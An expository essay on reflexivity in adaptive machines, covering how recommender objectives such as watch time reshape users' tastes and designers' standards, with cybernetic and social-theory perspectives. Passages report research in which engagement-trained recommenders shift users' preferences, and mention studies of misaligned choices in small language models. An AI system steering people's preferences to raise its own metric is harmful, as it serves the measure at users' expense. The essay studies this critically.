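# Reflexivity in Adaptive Machines: How Objectives Change the People They Serve and the People Who Set Them

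## How a machine's objective acts back on people

A situation is reflexive when a description, prediction or objective changes the thing it is about. Traffic forecasts are reflexive, unlike weather forecasts, because drivers who read about a jam on one road take another. Adaptive machines are a more complicated case. Someone gives a machine a measure of success, and the machine acts on people to raise that measure and adjusts to how they respond. The people, including whoever chose the measure, may change in the process. Cyberneticians, sociologists, economists and computer scientists have each described parts of this process in their own vocabulary.

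### Feedback, objectives and recommender systems

Feedback is a process in which the result of one action becomes an input to the next. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and keeps it near a target by switching the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Engineers call this negative feedback because it shrinks the gap between the actual state and the target. Positive feedback widens the gap, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and a hum grows into a howl.

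An adaptive machine changes its own rule of action in response to results, whereas an ordinary thermostat always follows the same rule. The machine's objective is the measure of success that people build or train it to raise, and its designer is any person or team that chooses, weights or revises that objective. Objectives usually stand in for something harder to measure. For example, a video service may want contented viewers, but its logs don't record contentment, so it counts clicks or minutes watched.

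A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually from records of past behaviour. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the standard procedure. A model learns a scoring function $s(u,i,c)$ from the logs of many users, which estimates how likely user $u$ is to engage with item $i$ in context $c$, such as the hour or the device. The system scores a large set of candidates and shows the highest-scoring ones in descending order. In one influential family of models, the score is an inner product, $s(u,i)=p_u^\top q_i$, where $p_u$ is a list of numbers representing the user's tastes and $q_i$ is a matching list for the item. If each list has one number for comedy and one for horror, a user at (3, 0) and a film at (2, 1) give a score of 3×2 + 0×1 = 6. The model infers $p_u$ from what the user did, so $p_u$ does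 not distinguish tastes she already had from those she acquired through earlier recommendations.

YouTube says its recommendation system learns every day from more than 80 billion signals, including clicks, watch time, survey answers and likes. The system's recommendations shape users' behaviour, which becomes training data for the next version. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes this cycle in recommenders generally.

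### One video feed and three loops

The following example and its figures are invented. A video service runs a personal feed on its home page. The team in charge wants viewers to feel that they spent their time well but cannot measure that, so it trains the feed to maximise watch time. In January one viewer, Ruth, watches 20 minutes of bicycle repair a day and 5 minutes of political talk shows. She has no reason to keep watching repair videos once her bicycle works, but talk shows run for hours and new ones appear daily. When the feed places a talk show at the top of her page, her session tends to lengthen, so the next version of the feed places more of them there. In December she watches 10 minutes of repair and 60 of talk shows a day, and sincerely says that talk shows are what she likes. Her daily watch time has risen from 25 minutes to 70, and the total across millions of such viewers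 has risen in the same way. The team now asks whether watch time went up instead of whether viewers were glad they had come, as it did in January.

The story runs together three loops, any of which can occur without the others.

In the prediction loop, a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. The feed assigns a talk-show clip a high expected watch time, so it shows the clip first. Viewers pay extra attention to whatever is at the top of a list, relevant or not (an effect that De Pasquale and colleagues list as position bias), so the clip gets the watch time that was predicted. Another clip with a low score appears forty rows down, where Ruth never scrolls, so she never produces the viewing data that could raise its score. This can happen without any change in her tastes, and she might have preferred the buried clip all along. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues,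 2021) gives the usual example from outside media, a bank that estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that is false at first but comes true because people act on it. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital model that flags a patient as likely to return soon after discharge. The flag prompts staff to arrange follow-up care, which keeps the patient well and makes the prediction wrong.

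In the preference loop, the objective changes the preferences that its designers meant it to serve. Ruth's December tastes are real, and a feed that scores talk shows highly for her now predicts correctly, so better prediction would not fix the problem. The feed serves her well if judged by what she wants in December, but judged by what she wanted in January, it takes an extra 55 minutes a day for something she cared little about. Watch time cannot show whether the feed serves her well, because it counts minutes gained by finding what Ruth liked the same as minutes gained by changing what she liked.

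Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that the usual engagement measures assign no value, good or bad, to preference shifts, meaning changes in what a person wants that a system's actions cause. A system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still count as performing well if the user stayed engaged. They also explain that a system trained for long-run engagement might shift preferences without anybody intending it, because some tastes are easier to satisfy. More material may exist for those tastes, or people who strongly hold them may engage more. In their simulation, a recommender trained on long-run engagement moved the simulated users toward similar tastes, and a short-sighted recommender did the same more weakly. However, the simulated users had a built-in tendency to adopt convenient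 preferences, so the result shows that the incentive can lead a recommender to shift preferences but doesn't show how often this happens on real platforms.

In the designer loop, the machine's operation changes the designer who sets the next objective. The team sees the watch-time chart every morning but almost never hears about any regrets Ruth may have. Bonuses depend on watch time. When somebody proposes a new objective, the team tries it and drops it if watch time falls, so the team is still judging possible replacements by the old objective.

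The designer loop is easily confused with learning, but it requires a change in the team's standard of success. A team that replaces watch time after finding it to be a poor sign of contentment has only changed how it measures the same standard. Both processes produce a new objective, so an outsider who sees only the sequence of objectives cannot tell which one occurred. The outsider would also need to know what the team counted as success before the machine ran, and whether its members still accept that as a basis for criticism afterwards.

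### YouTube's change of objective

YouTube is a close real counterpart to the invented service. According to Business Insider, the team under Cristos Goodrow had its recommender maximise clicks in early 2011. The surge in views at first felt like a success, but the team thought worse of it after studying what users were doing. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared ranking by clicks to recommending a television programme because many people had flipped past it while channel-surfing.

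YouTube replaced clicks with watch time as the objective of its recommendation system. It told creators that more watching signals happier viewers, and it took improvements in figures such as average view duration as a solid indication that its recommendations had become more engaging. This reasoning is circular, because engineers had set the system to increase viewing time and the company then read the increase as a sign that the change had been right. A feed that left viewers restless and unable to stop could have produced the same increase. *Agentic AI* (2026) adds a revenue explanation to the company's own, since longer sessions lead directly to more advertising, and treats whether watch time tracks satisfaction as unresolved.

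Bergen and Shaw (2019) reported in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* that YouTube used its metrics as targets for most business and technical decisions, including staff pay, and that it had begun to track "quality watch time" before settling how the measure worked. In February 2026, a lawyer in a Los Angeles trial over social media addiction questioned Goodrow about an old company goal of more than a billion viewing hours a day. He replied that the service aims to give people value and was never built to maximise the time they spend on it, according to The Straits Times' *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value, not addiction*.

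This record offers evidence both for and against the designer loop. Tying pay and targets to a metric creates the conditions in which a team's standard might drift toward that metric. Yet the same firm chose to give up clicks after they surged, which it could do only by judging the surge against something else, whether viewers' satisfaction or revenue.

### Change that would have happened anyway

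Ruth may have turned to politics because an election was coming. Fybish and Susnjak call a change exogenous when it comes from outside the deployed model and endogenous when the model's use causes it. In a hospital, an ageing population is an exogenous change because it alters the data whatever software the hospital runs, while a triage model can cause an endogenous change by altering which patients arrive and when. The designer sees both as drift in the incoming data, and simply retraining on the latest data doesn't show which one occurred.

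Separating them requires an estimate of what would have happened without the machine. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, imagine a shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon who clicks on a recommended hat. Counting clicks would attribute that visit to the recommender, but someone shopping for gloves might well have searched for a hat anyway. The researchers therefore looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the product recommended beside them stayed flat. The extra clicks on the recommendation during the jump then measure what it caused. From more than 4,000 such products, they estimated that at least 75% of the recommendation clicks would likely have happened regardless. The figure concerns page views at one shop in 2013 and 2014 and is weak evidence about tastes, but it is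 a good reason not to read Ruth's log as a record of what the feed did to her.

Measuring a recommender's effect on people's tastes requires other comparisons. Carroll and colleagues compare against how preferences would evolve if users received random recommendations, which they use to approximate having no recommender. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) uses automated viewers that first watch an identical sequence of videos, so that YouTube's system has the same evidence about each of them, and then watch different ones. Comparing them removes the share of viewing that comes from a user's own choices.

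In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on changed some political opinions, but switching it off did not reverse those changes, apparently in part because users kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to. A study that only removes an algorithmic feed can therefore find no effect even if the feed changed people's opinions when it was introduced.

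A matching test of the designer loop would need comparable teams, some with the machine's charts and some without. That is hard to arrange when a firm has one team and one main objective at a time.

### Five answers and the questions that divide them

Cybernetics is the general study of feedback and control. Its second-order form counts the observer as part of the system, whereas its first-order form leaves the observer outside. On the second-order view, designers should include themselves in the system they are describing.

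Social theorists expect people to reinterpret themselves in response to labels. If the service labels Ruth a politics viewer, she may come to think of herself as a political person and act accordingly. The service would then need to revise the label.

Economists and machine-learning researchers propose modeling people's reactions and solving for them. Perdomo and colleagues, for instance, look for a model that remains the best fit to the data its own use produces.

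Researchers on preference change hold that when a person's preferences change, so does the standard for judging how well a machine serves them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later orders it to get her some. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each is either prone to reward unwanted influence on the person or too cautious to be practical.

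Sceptics reply that this is ordinary feedback, which ordinary engineering can handle. De Pasquale and colleagues take nearly that position in practice, though they are writing about fairness and not arguing against cybernetics. They model users, creators and the recommender as one coupled dynamical system and treat the recommender's design as a control problem, but their model leaves out the team that picks the objective. A sceptic would say that modellers can always add an equation for the team, but a second-order cybernetician would ask who writes that equation and by what standard.

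These answers differ on four questions. One is how much, if at all, the machine changes its users beyond how they would have changed without it. If it hardly changes them, the preference loop is a theoretical worry and watch time is at worst a crude measure of fixed tastes.

Widespread descriptions of AI might also help to produce the behaviour they describe, because developers train language models on large bodies of text, and much of that text now discusses how AI systems behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small models. On one set of scenarios, adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the training text cut the rate of misaligned choices, those that conflict with what developers or users intend, from 45% to 9%. These models had not yet gone through post-training, the later stage in which developers train for desired behaviour.

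It is also disputed whether designers' standards change, and not just their information. This question matters most to the cybernetic answer, because a designer whose standard stays fixed can be treated as outside the system with little loss.

Even if all three loops are real, second-order cybernetics may offer only a new description of what a team already does when it runs controlled experiments, surveys its viewers and reviews its metrics. It would add guidance only if applying it meant taking a step that such a team would otherwise leave out.

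## The cybernetic view: whoever sets the goal is part of the system

Cyberneticians usually say "purpose" or "goal" where engineers say "objective." Early cyberneticians worried that people would give a machine the wrong purpose. Later ones argued that whoever chooses the purpose is part of the system the machine acts on, so the purpose can change as the machine runs.

### The purpose we really desire

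Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who brought the word "cybernetics" into scientific use in 1948, was mainly concerned with speed. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He can switch the factory off at any moment, but he does not know that he needs to. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with healthy muscles cannot stand because he can no longer sense his body's position.

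His famous warning is therefore conditional. If a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that people cannot effectively interfere once they have started it, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". This condition applies only partly to the team behind Ruth's video feed. The team can retrain the feed whenever it likes, but like the bottle maker it doesn't know when it should, because its charts never record viewers' regrets.

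Wiener assumed that people already have the purpose they really desire and may fail to convey it to the machine. On that assumption, a designer who took enough care at the start would be safe. But Ruth's team might have taken every care in January and still have wanted something else by December. Wiener came closer to this problem when he recalled that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters, and observed that automation removes much of the designer's understanding of how a machine reaches its conclusions. Neither observation, however, implies that what the master or designer wants will change.

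### Seeing an arc of the circuit

The anthropologist Gregory Bateson took part in the early cybernetics conferences with Wiener. In *Conscious Purpose versus Nature*, Bateson (1968) used the steam-engine governor as his model of a circuit. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls swings outward, which reduces the fuel supply and slows the engine. Speed and fuel supply affect each other, so neither is simply the cause of the other.

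People pursuing a purpose tend to reason in a line: they want D, know that B leads to C and C to D, and so do B. Bateson (1972), in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, argued that such reasoning picks out only one arc of a circuit. Ruth's team knows that talk shows lengthen sessions and that longer sessions raise watch time. It may never consider the rest of the circuit, in which higher watch time brings bonuses and bonuses affect what the team regards as a good feed.

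Bateson's example of Prohibition shows another way a goal can affect later decisions about it, one that doesn't require anyone to change their mind. The American ban on alcohol created a new profession, the bootlegger, and the police changed in order to control it. When repeal came up, one could expect the bootleggers, and possibly the police, to favour keeping the ban because the policy had given them an interest in its survival. A firm that hires specialists in raising watch time may likewise create a group with an interest in keeping that objective.

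Bateson also denied that anyone can control a public from outside. A propagandist needs informants to tell him what people are saying about his propaganda, and he then has to respond to what they say. Bateson thought that companies almost require people to narrow their purposes. When a "Mr. Smith" enters the boardroom, his colleagues expect him to think only of the company's purposes, though Bateson considered it fortunate that he cannot entirely do so.

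These are illustrations without measurements, and Bateson's assertion that nature always punishes a lack of "systemic wisdom" goes far beyond them. One of his own cases counts against it. He called medicine a bag of tricks because doctors attack one disease at a time without understanding the body as a whole, but his example was the polio vaccine, which worked, and he granted that some of the tricks are very valuable. Ignoring part of a circuit does harm only when that part has a large enough effect, which one has to find out case by case.

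### Observed systems and observing systems

Bateson placed the planner inside the circuit. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian physicist who worked at the University of Illinois, extended this to anyone who describes a system. Scott (2004), in *Second-order cybernetics*, dates von Foerster's distinction between first-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observed systems, and second-order cybernetics, the cybernetics of observing systems, to 1974. An engineer who models a house's boiler and thermostat is studying an observed system. The observing system includes the engineer, who decided to include the boiler in the model and leave out the family's quarrels over the temperature.

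Von Foerster (1979), in *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, also reported a version of this distinction by the British cybernetician Gordon Pask that applies more directly to designers. In Pask's first-order analysis the observer stipulates the system's purpose, and in the second-order analysis he stipulates his own. A team that declares the feed's purpose to be watch time has stipulated the system's purpose. To stipulate its own, it would have to say what it wants from running a feed and why.

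Von Foerster's general argument is weaker than this application of it. He rejected as nonsense the rule that an observer's properties must stay out of his descriptions, because nobody could describe anything without having properties. But it doesn't follow that the description has to mention them. A nurse needs eyes to read a thermometer, but her note of 39°C is just as good without mentioning them. His example of obscenity is much better. If Mr. X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr. X and very little about the painting. Objectives resemble obscenity more than temperature, since what a video feed ought to maximise depends on what somebody wants from it, and nothing in the feed itself determines that.

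In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, addressed to family therapists in Paris, von Foerster (1991) recast the distinction as a choice between two questions, "Am I apart from the universe?" and "Am I part of the universe?" Someone apart from the universe watches it through a peephole, while someone who is part of it changes both himself and the world whenever he acts. Von Foerster held that no rule of logic or evidence can settle which view is right, so each person has to choose and is then responsible for the choice.

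Whether a designer declares herself part of the universe or apart from it does not determine whether her machine has changed her. In either case, a year of watch-time charts may have left her standards as they were or changed them a great deal. A good enough comparison could settle which happened, since this is a factual question. Silverman (2023), in *Recursively Contextual Identity*, lists several meanings that writers have given second-order cybernetics, including cybernetics applied to itself, an ethical stance and a period in the field's history. None of these is a causal claim about designers, but one can assemble such a claim from what Bateson and von Foerster wrote.

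### The objective as a variable

The argument runs as follows.

1. A designer in some state, meaning a set of beliefs, tastes, incentives and standards, chooses an objective.
2. A machine pursuing that objective changes the designer's world.
3. The changed world alters the designer's state.
4. The designer, now in the altered state, keeps or revises the objective.

The later objective therefore depends in part on the earlier one. In symbols, let $h_t$ be the designer's state at time $t$, $g_t$ the objective and $w_t$ the state of the world. The designer chooses $g_t=c(h_t)$, the machine produces $w_{t+1}=m(w_t,g_t)$, and the designer's state becomes $h_{t+1}=f(h_t,w_{t+1})$. Substituting each into the next gives

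$$g_{t+1}=c\big(f(h_t,\,m(w_t,g_t))\big).$$

The present objective $g_t$ appears on the right-hand side, so the objective is a variable inside the system. The outdoor temperature, by contrast, is an outside input to a heating system, because the boiler does not affect it.

The argument assumes that a person in some state chooses the objective, which few people would deny, and that somebody chooses again later. It therefore doesn't apply to the most dangerous machine in Wiener's article, the one that can't be stopped. That machine allows no second choice, so its objective stays fixed however much its designer comes to regret it.

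The machine must change the designer's world as well as the user's. It usually will, because anyone who wants to steer people has to collect reports about them, as Bateson's example of the propagandist shows. But the reports include only what somebody chose to measure, and people can respond to them without wanting something new. A propagandist who hears that a slogan has failed writes another slogan for the same cause. Similarly, a thermostat responds to the room's temperature without changing its target.

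It is easy to grant that the machine alters the designer's state, because reading a chart changes anyone's state slightly. But "state" covers both information and standards, and the argument holds whether the designer's standards have changed or she has merely learned something. It therefore shows that the objective can vary with the machine's operation. We need separate evidence to tell whether the standard behind the objective varies too.

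Finally, the machine has to alter the same part of the designer's state that the choice of objective depends on. If the machine made a team richer and prouder, but the choice of objective depended entirely on what a regulator allowed, every link in the argument would hold, yet the old objective would not influence the new one.

When all of this holds, the loop exists, and treating the objective as an outside input is, strictly speaking, a mistake. The mistake may be harmless if the effect is small enough, just as engineers can ignore the upward pull of a dropped ball on the Earth.

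An invented example shows how much remains unsettled. Suppose a team ranks videos by a mixture of watch time and survey satisfaction. Without the machine's influence, the team would give watch time a weight of 50 out of 100, but it currently gives 60. At each review, the gap between the actual weight and 50 is multiplied by $k$, the combined strength of all the links.

| $k$ | After one review | After two | After three | Behaviour |
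|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.1 | 50.001 | 50.00001 | The influence is negligible |
| 0.5 | 55 | 52.5 | 51.25 | The gap fades |
| 1.2 | 62 | 64.4 | 67.28 | The gap grows |
| −0.5 | 45 | 52.5 | 48.75 | The team overcorrects, then settles |

The objective is a variable inside the system in every row, so the argument gives no reason to expect one row over another. Bateson described both circuits that damp a disturbance, like the governor, and circuits that run away, like arms races. YouTube's decision to abandon clicks after a surge in clicks looks more like the last row than the third, though the team may have learned that clicks were a poor measure. The speed depends on how often the team reviews its objective as well as on $k$. With $k=1.2$, the gap doubles in about four reviews, which takes a month if reviews are weekly and four years if they are annual.

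A growing weight on watch time isn't necessarily a bad sign, since the team may have found good evidence that watch time tracks satisfaction better than it had thought. Distinguishing this from drift requires looking at the team's reasons for the change as well as its causes.

### Design as conversation

Pask's conversation theory is about how people arrive at such reasons together. Dubberly and Pangaro's *Cybernetics and Design* describes a conversation, in Pask's sense, as an interaction between two or more participants who can each reflect on their own goals and discuss them. Sending an instruction does not qualify. Suppose a woman turns the heating up to 21°C and her husband turns it back down. Each is pursuing a fixed goal, and the thermostat stays at whichever setting was chosen last. If they talk instead, she may explain that she is cold while reading in the evening, and he that he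 can't sleep in a warm room. They agree to let the house cool from eleven o'clock. This plan replaces both original goals, and the couple can now act together because each has learned why the other wanted a different temperature.

A feed that adjusts to Ruth's clicks does not converse with her in this sense, because it cannot discuss its objective. Dubberly and Pangaro likewise excluded scripted chatbots and the late-2010s versions of Siri and Alexa.

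Their case for treating design as conversation starts with feedback. A designer can compare a draft with a goal and reduce the difference, but somebody must first set the goal. Outside design schools, they argue, the goal is seldom given in advance. Designers often discover by making something that they should pursue a different goal. This difficulty is greatest with what Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called wicked problems, such as water supply or social justice, where people disagree even about what the problem is. A designer working on such a problem is always part of the situation, and her choice of which facts to emphasise reflects her values. She should therefore state those values and defend them with arguments that colleagues, and anyone else affected by the design, can challenge.

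The architect Ranulph Glanville, a student of Pask's, held that design and cybernetics are two aspects of the same thing. He thought that even someone drawing alone is in conversation, because the person who draws becomes the person who looks. He also insisted that design knowledge is tacit. Dubberly and Pangaro disagree, arguing that teams can't coordinate around knowledge that nobody has put into words. Their position is more useful for machines with objectives, because nobody can check an unstated standard for drift.

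Dubberly and Pangaro argue from experience and other writers' work, and do not compare teams that worked this way with teams that did not. They derive the need for second-order cybernetics from wicked problems, so their case is weaker for a team whose goal nobody disputes. They also concede that ordinary problem-solving can require conversation, so a team may talk constantly about its work without reconsidering its goal.

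Still, asking for reasons in conversation brings out the difference between an explanation and a justification, which the causal argument does not. If somebody asks Ruth's team why it now judges the feed by minutes, "because our bonuses depend on minutes" may be a true explanation, but it is a poor justification. Asking works badly, however, when everyone present has spent the year looking at the same chart. They may sincerely agree, and so may Ruth, who by December likes talk shows. The conversation needs someone whom the feed has influenced less, or a record of what the team said it wanted in January.

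### Who observes the observer?

If the machine may have changed the team, somebody should check the team's judgement. But that person relies on reports the same machine helped to produce, so their judgement needs checking too. Either the series of observers never ends, or it ends with someone nobody observes, who is the detached observer von Foerster wanted to abolish.

Wiener and Bateson each described a form of this regress. Wiener noted that a chess player can think about tactics, strategy, the considerations that should govern strategy, how much of the past is still relevant to those considerations, and so on. He called it futile to search for the best policy at every level. Bateson pointed out that a television set built to display its own workings would need extra circuitry. The set would then have to display the workings of that circuitry too, so each addition would leave it further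 from a complete report.

When Yveline Rey asked von Foerster in an interview whether one could go on to a third-order cybernetics, he said that one could, but that it would create nothing new, because second-order cybernetics already consists of concepts that apply to themselves. Similarly, a grammar of English can be written in English, and its rules will cover its own sentences without any need for a further language. His reply is a good answer to the worry that the theory requires endless new theories. It doesn't help the team looking for a reviewer, because a grammar can contain mistakes that writing it in English doesn't expose.

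Another worry is that statements about oneself lead to logical paradoxes, like that of the man who says he is lying. Von Foerster replied that mathematicians now had rigorous ways of handling self-reference and infinite recursion. Some endless recursions have definite results. Starting from any number, repeatedly pressing the cosine key on a calculator set to radians brings the display to about 0.739. Others, such as repeatedly doubling any number except zero, never settle. The mathematics shows that a system containing its own observer can be coherent, but not whether a particular team's standards will settle.

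The best practical reply is the modest one that Wiener and Bateson suggest, which is to accept incomplete knowledge. Good chess players win with incomplete evaluations, and Bateson concluded that people must settle for a very limited awareness of themselves. An accountant can find a false invoice without a second accountant checking her. Similarly, a reviewer can notice that a team has started to value minutes for their own sake, provided that her own pay and habits don't depend on minutes. The team can question her in return, so two parties check each other instead of relying on an endless series of observers. Neither can certify that its own standard hasn't changed, and if both have drifted in the same direction, neither will notice.

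## The view from social theory: people respond to how they are described

Cyberneticians used a general argument about observation to place the observer inside the system. Sociologists and philosophers reached a similar view from particular cases in which a description changed how people acted, and so changed whether the description was true. Experiments and historical records give some idea of how large such effects are.

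### The rumour and the bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) imagines a sound bank in 1932 and a rumour that it cannot repay its depositors. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so each withdrawal brings it closer to failure, and more people believe the rumour as the queue grows. Two days later the bank is insolvent. The depositors can cite its collapse as proof that they were right, although it would have survived for years without the rumour.

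Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for such cases, in which a false belief provokes the behaviour that makes it true. He contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict. He also named the opposite case, the "suicidal" or self-defeating prophecy. The hospital flag that keeps a patient from returning is an example. A forecaster who knows how people will react to a public forecast can sometimes allow for their reaction and still be right.

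The philosopher Karl Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts, whether it helps cause the event or prevent it. In the legend, a king abandons his infant son because an oracle has said that the boy will kill him, and the son later kills the king without recognizing him as his father. The investor George Soros built a theory of markets on the idea that beliefs and facts affect each other. Investors' beliefs about a company move its share price, and a high price lets the company raise money cheaply, which improves the prospects that the investors were judging.

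*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) adds two tests to Merton's definition. The first is that a different belief would have led to a different outcome. The second is that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened, thinking that their belief only reflected the facts. British drivers keep left because each expects the others to, but they know this, so Biggs counts it as a convention rather than a self-fulfilling prophecy. One of Merton's own examples may fail the first test. Merton wrote that white Americans thought Black children less able, spent little on their schools, and then cited the poor results as evidence. Biggs suspects that the belief was mostly an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have changed the spending.

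The historical record also suggests that rumours rarely destroyed flourishing banks like the one in Merton's parable, though they could. Biggs reports that the American banks that failed in the 1930s already differed financially from those that survived, even in the Chicago panic of 1932, where the parable is set. A run could force a sound bank to suspend withdrawals for a time, but solvent banks could usually survive because large depositors knew more about the banks' finances and kept their money in.

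### Hacking's looping effect

Merton's depositors change a bank, but the philosopher Ian Hacking was interested in people who themselves change because of how others classify them, and whose changes then alter the classification. He called this the looping effect. His best-known example is multiple personality, which he discussed again in the London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* (2006).

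The loop began around 1970, when some psychiatrists, after a few sensational cases, started to diagnose patients as having more than one personality.

Experts and institutions then spread it through clinics, a professional society, weekend courses for therapists and television talk shows. They taught what people took to be the basic facts, including that sexual abuse in early childhood caused the condition and that 5% of the population had it.

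People responded to the classification. More and more unhappy people showed the expected symptoms of multiple personality, and the symptoms then grew stranger. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Patients also "remembered" the abuse that the theory required. By 1991 Hacking could visit a bar for people with the condition, a few years after predicting that no such place could exist.

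Finally, the experts revised the classification. Having many personalities became a standard symptom, and therapists tried to draw out more of them, so the next patients encountered a different diagnosis than the first patients had. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting many separate personalities, and patients stopped presenting them.

Hacking claimed only that in 1955 being a multiple was not "a way to be a person", meaning that nobody lived, worked or dealt with family and doctors as one. He was not accusing the patients of faking, and he set aside the question of whether undiagnosed multiples had existed in 1955. He also thought that high-functioning autism was not a way to be a person before 1950, although he had no doubt that people with those traits existed then.

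His account is closer than Merton's to the cybernetic one, because the experts are part of the loop and their ideas change too. But a psychiatrist who comes to expect seventeen personalities instead of three has changed her beliefs about patients, and she may still have the same goal of making them well. The looping effect therefore supports the idea that classifiers learn from people they have already changed, but not the stronger idea that their standards of success change.

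The evidence is historical, so nobody can test what would have happened in the 1980s without the talk shows. Hacking describes a sceptical doctor in Ontario who asked any patient announcing multiple personalities for her health insurance card and told her he would treat only the person named on it. Hacking thought that a patient convinced by this doctor would probably become a very different person from one treated by a doctor who believed in the diagnosis. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have turned out with the other doctor.

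### Marijuana, wolves and awareness

In his early work, Hacking sharply distinguished kinds of people from natural kinds such as copper or tigers, arguing that only people respond to being classified. Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, replied that classification changes other things too. Growers raise marijuana in attics and wardrobes because the law classes it as illegal, and this alters how the plants look. Sheep and pigs look different from their ancestors because breeders mate the animals that judges name "Best in Show".

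Hacking argued in defence that people, unlike plants, can become aware of how others describe them and change as a result. Cooper accepted this difference but denied that it was deep. She pointed out that only bacteria respond to antibiotics, yet nobody concludes from this that bacteria are not a natural kind. Saying that people change faster would not help either, since bacteria and viruses mutate quickly.

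Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, went further and described a complete loop without human subjects. On one theory of how dogs arose, people kept and bred the wolves they judged tamer. The descendants of those wolves became tamer still, so people needed new concepts, such as "golden retriever". Khalidi also argued that even in Hacking's main case, patients need not be aware of how they are classified, because they can take on the behaviour that therapists encourage without knowing the diagnosis or the theory behind it.

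In *Kinds of People* (2007), Hacking called his notion of a "human kind" totally confused and dropped the idea that "interactive kinds" form a distinct class, but he still held that people and the ways they are classified affect each other. He thought Cooper had missed the more basic problem that neither natural kinds nor human kinds are clear enough as classes for anyone to say whether they are distinct.

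Khalidi's point that a classification can change people without their awareness matters most for machines. A recommender system can class Ruth as a politics viewer without telling her. If it fills her page with talk shows, she may change because of what she sees, much as a wolf cub changes with handling without having any concept of tameness. Hiding the label from her would therefore not stop the loop. But if she learns of the label, she can dispute it, which a wolf cannot do. Khalidi notes that someone classed as a child abuser may reject the label and change his behaviour so that it no longer fits, and Hacking observed that gay people took back control of a classification that doctors had imposed on them. Institutions also react to labels, as universities do to league tables.

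Hacking called classified people "moving targets", but feedback from a classification can also stabilise the people it describes. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, argues that stabilising feedback causes problems for knowledge too, so the trouble with studying these kinds of people cannot simply be that they change. For example, if a video service shows the same programmes to everyone it has labelled a politics viewer, those viewers may grow more alike, and an analyst could mistake them for a natural type. Tsou (2025) adds that some conditions have a biological basis that stays stable whatever feedback their classification produces. Labels therefore differ in how much they change people.

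### A formula that moved prices

Economic theories can alter the markets they describe. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a set date. The formula's inputs are the share's current price, the fixed price, the time remaining, the interest rate and the share's volatility, a measure of how widely its price swings. For an option to buy a $100 share for $100 in a year's time, with an interest rate of zero, the formula gives about $8 if volatility is 20% a year and about $12 if it is 30%.

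The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that the formula helped to make prices fit it. As Biggs summarises his account, economists had the model before any organised options market existed, and the model helped to make such a market respectable. Traders then used it to work out expected returns, with the help of data sheets that one of its authors sold. Suppose the formula gives $8 for an option selling at $9.50. Traders who trust the formula will sell, and if enough of them do, the price will fall towards $8, whether or not $8 is a good estimate of what the option is worth. Economists eventually found that market prices matched the model closely.

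In the crash of October 1987, traders learned at great cost that the model underestimated how violently share prices could move. Afterwards the model fit option prices less well, as traders began to charge more than the formula allowed for protection against another crash. Their shared belief in the model could set the price of options, because that price is whatever traders agree on, but it could not limit how much share prices moved.

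The fact that prices closely matched a formula does not prove MacKenzie's claim, because traders might have arrived at the same prices if the formula was simply right. The break in 1987 lends his claim some support, since prices departed from the formula once traders stopped trusting it. But the crash also gave everyone new evidence about shares, so it did not test the effect of belief alone.

In another market example from Biggs, economists tested the hypothesis that share prices already reflect all relevant information. They found evidence against it: small firms' shares earned higher returns than large firms' shares. Investors, including the hypothesis's own author, then bought shares in small firms to profit from the gap. Their trades made the gap disappear from later data, so the finding no longer held and the market fit the hypothesis.

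### Songs with inverted rankings

Researchers can experimentally vary what people believe about a song's popularity, whereas they cannot assign financial theories to markets at random. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, set up a website where 12,207 people could play songs by obscure bands and download the ones they wanted. The site displayed how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Partway through, in one condition, the researchers inverted the ranking, so that newcomers saw the least popular song at the top. Because they had falsified the ranking themselves, they knew that the belief it encouraged was false at the start, which is hard to establish in most real cases.

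For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs gradually climbed back. *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006), an earlier experiment with 14,341 participants, compared people who could see others' choices with people who could not. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and harder to predict, but the best songs still rarely did badly.

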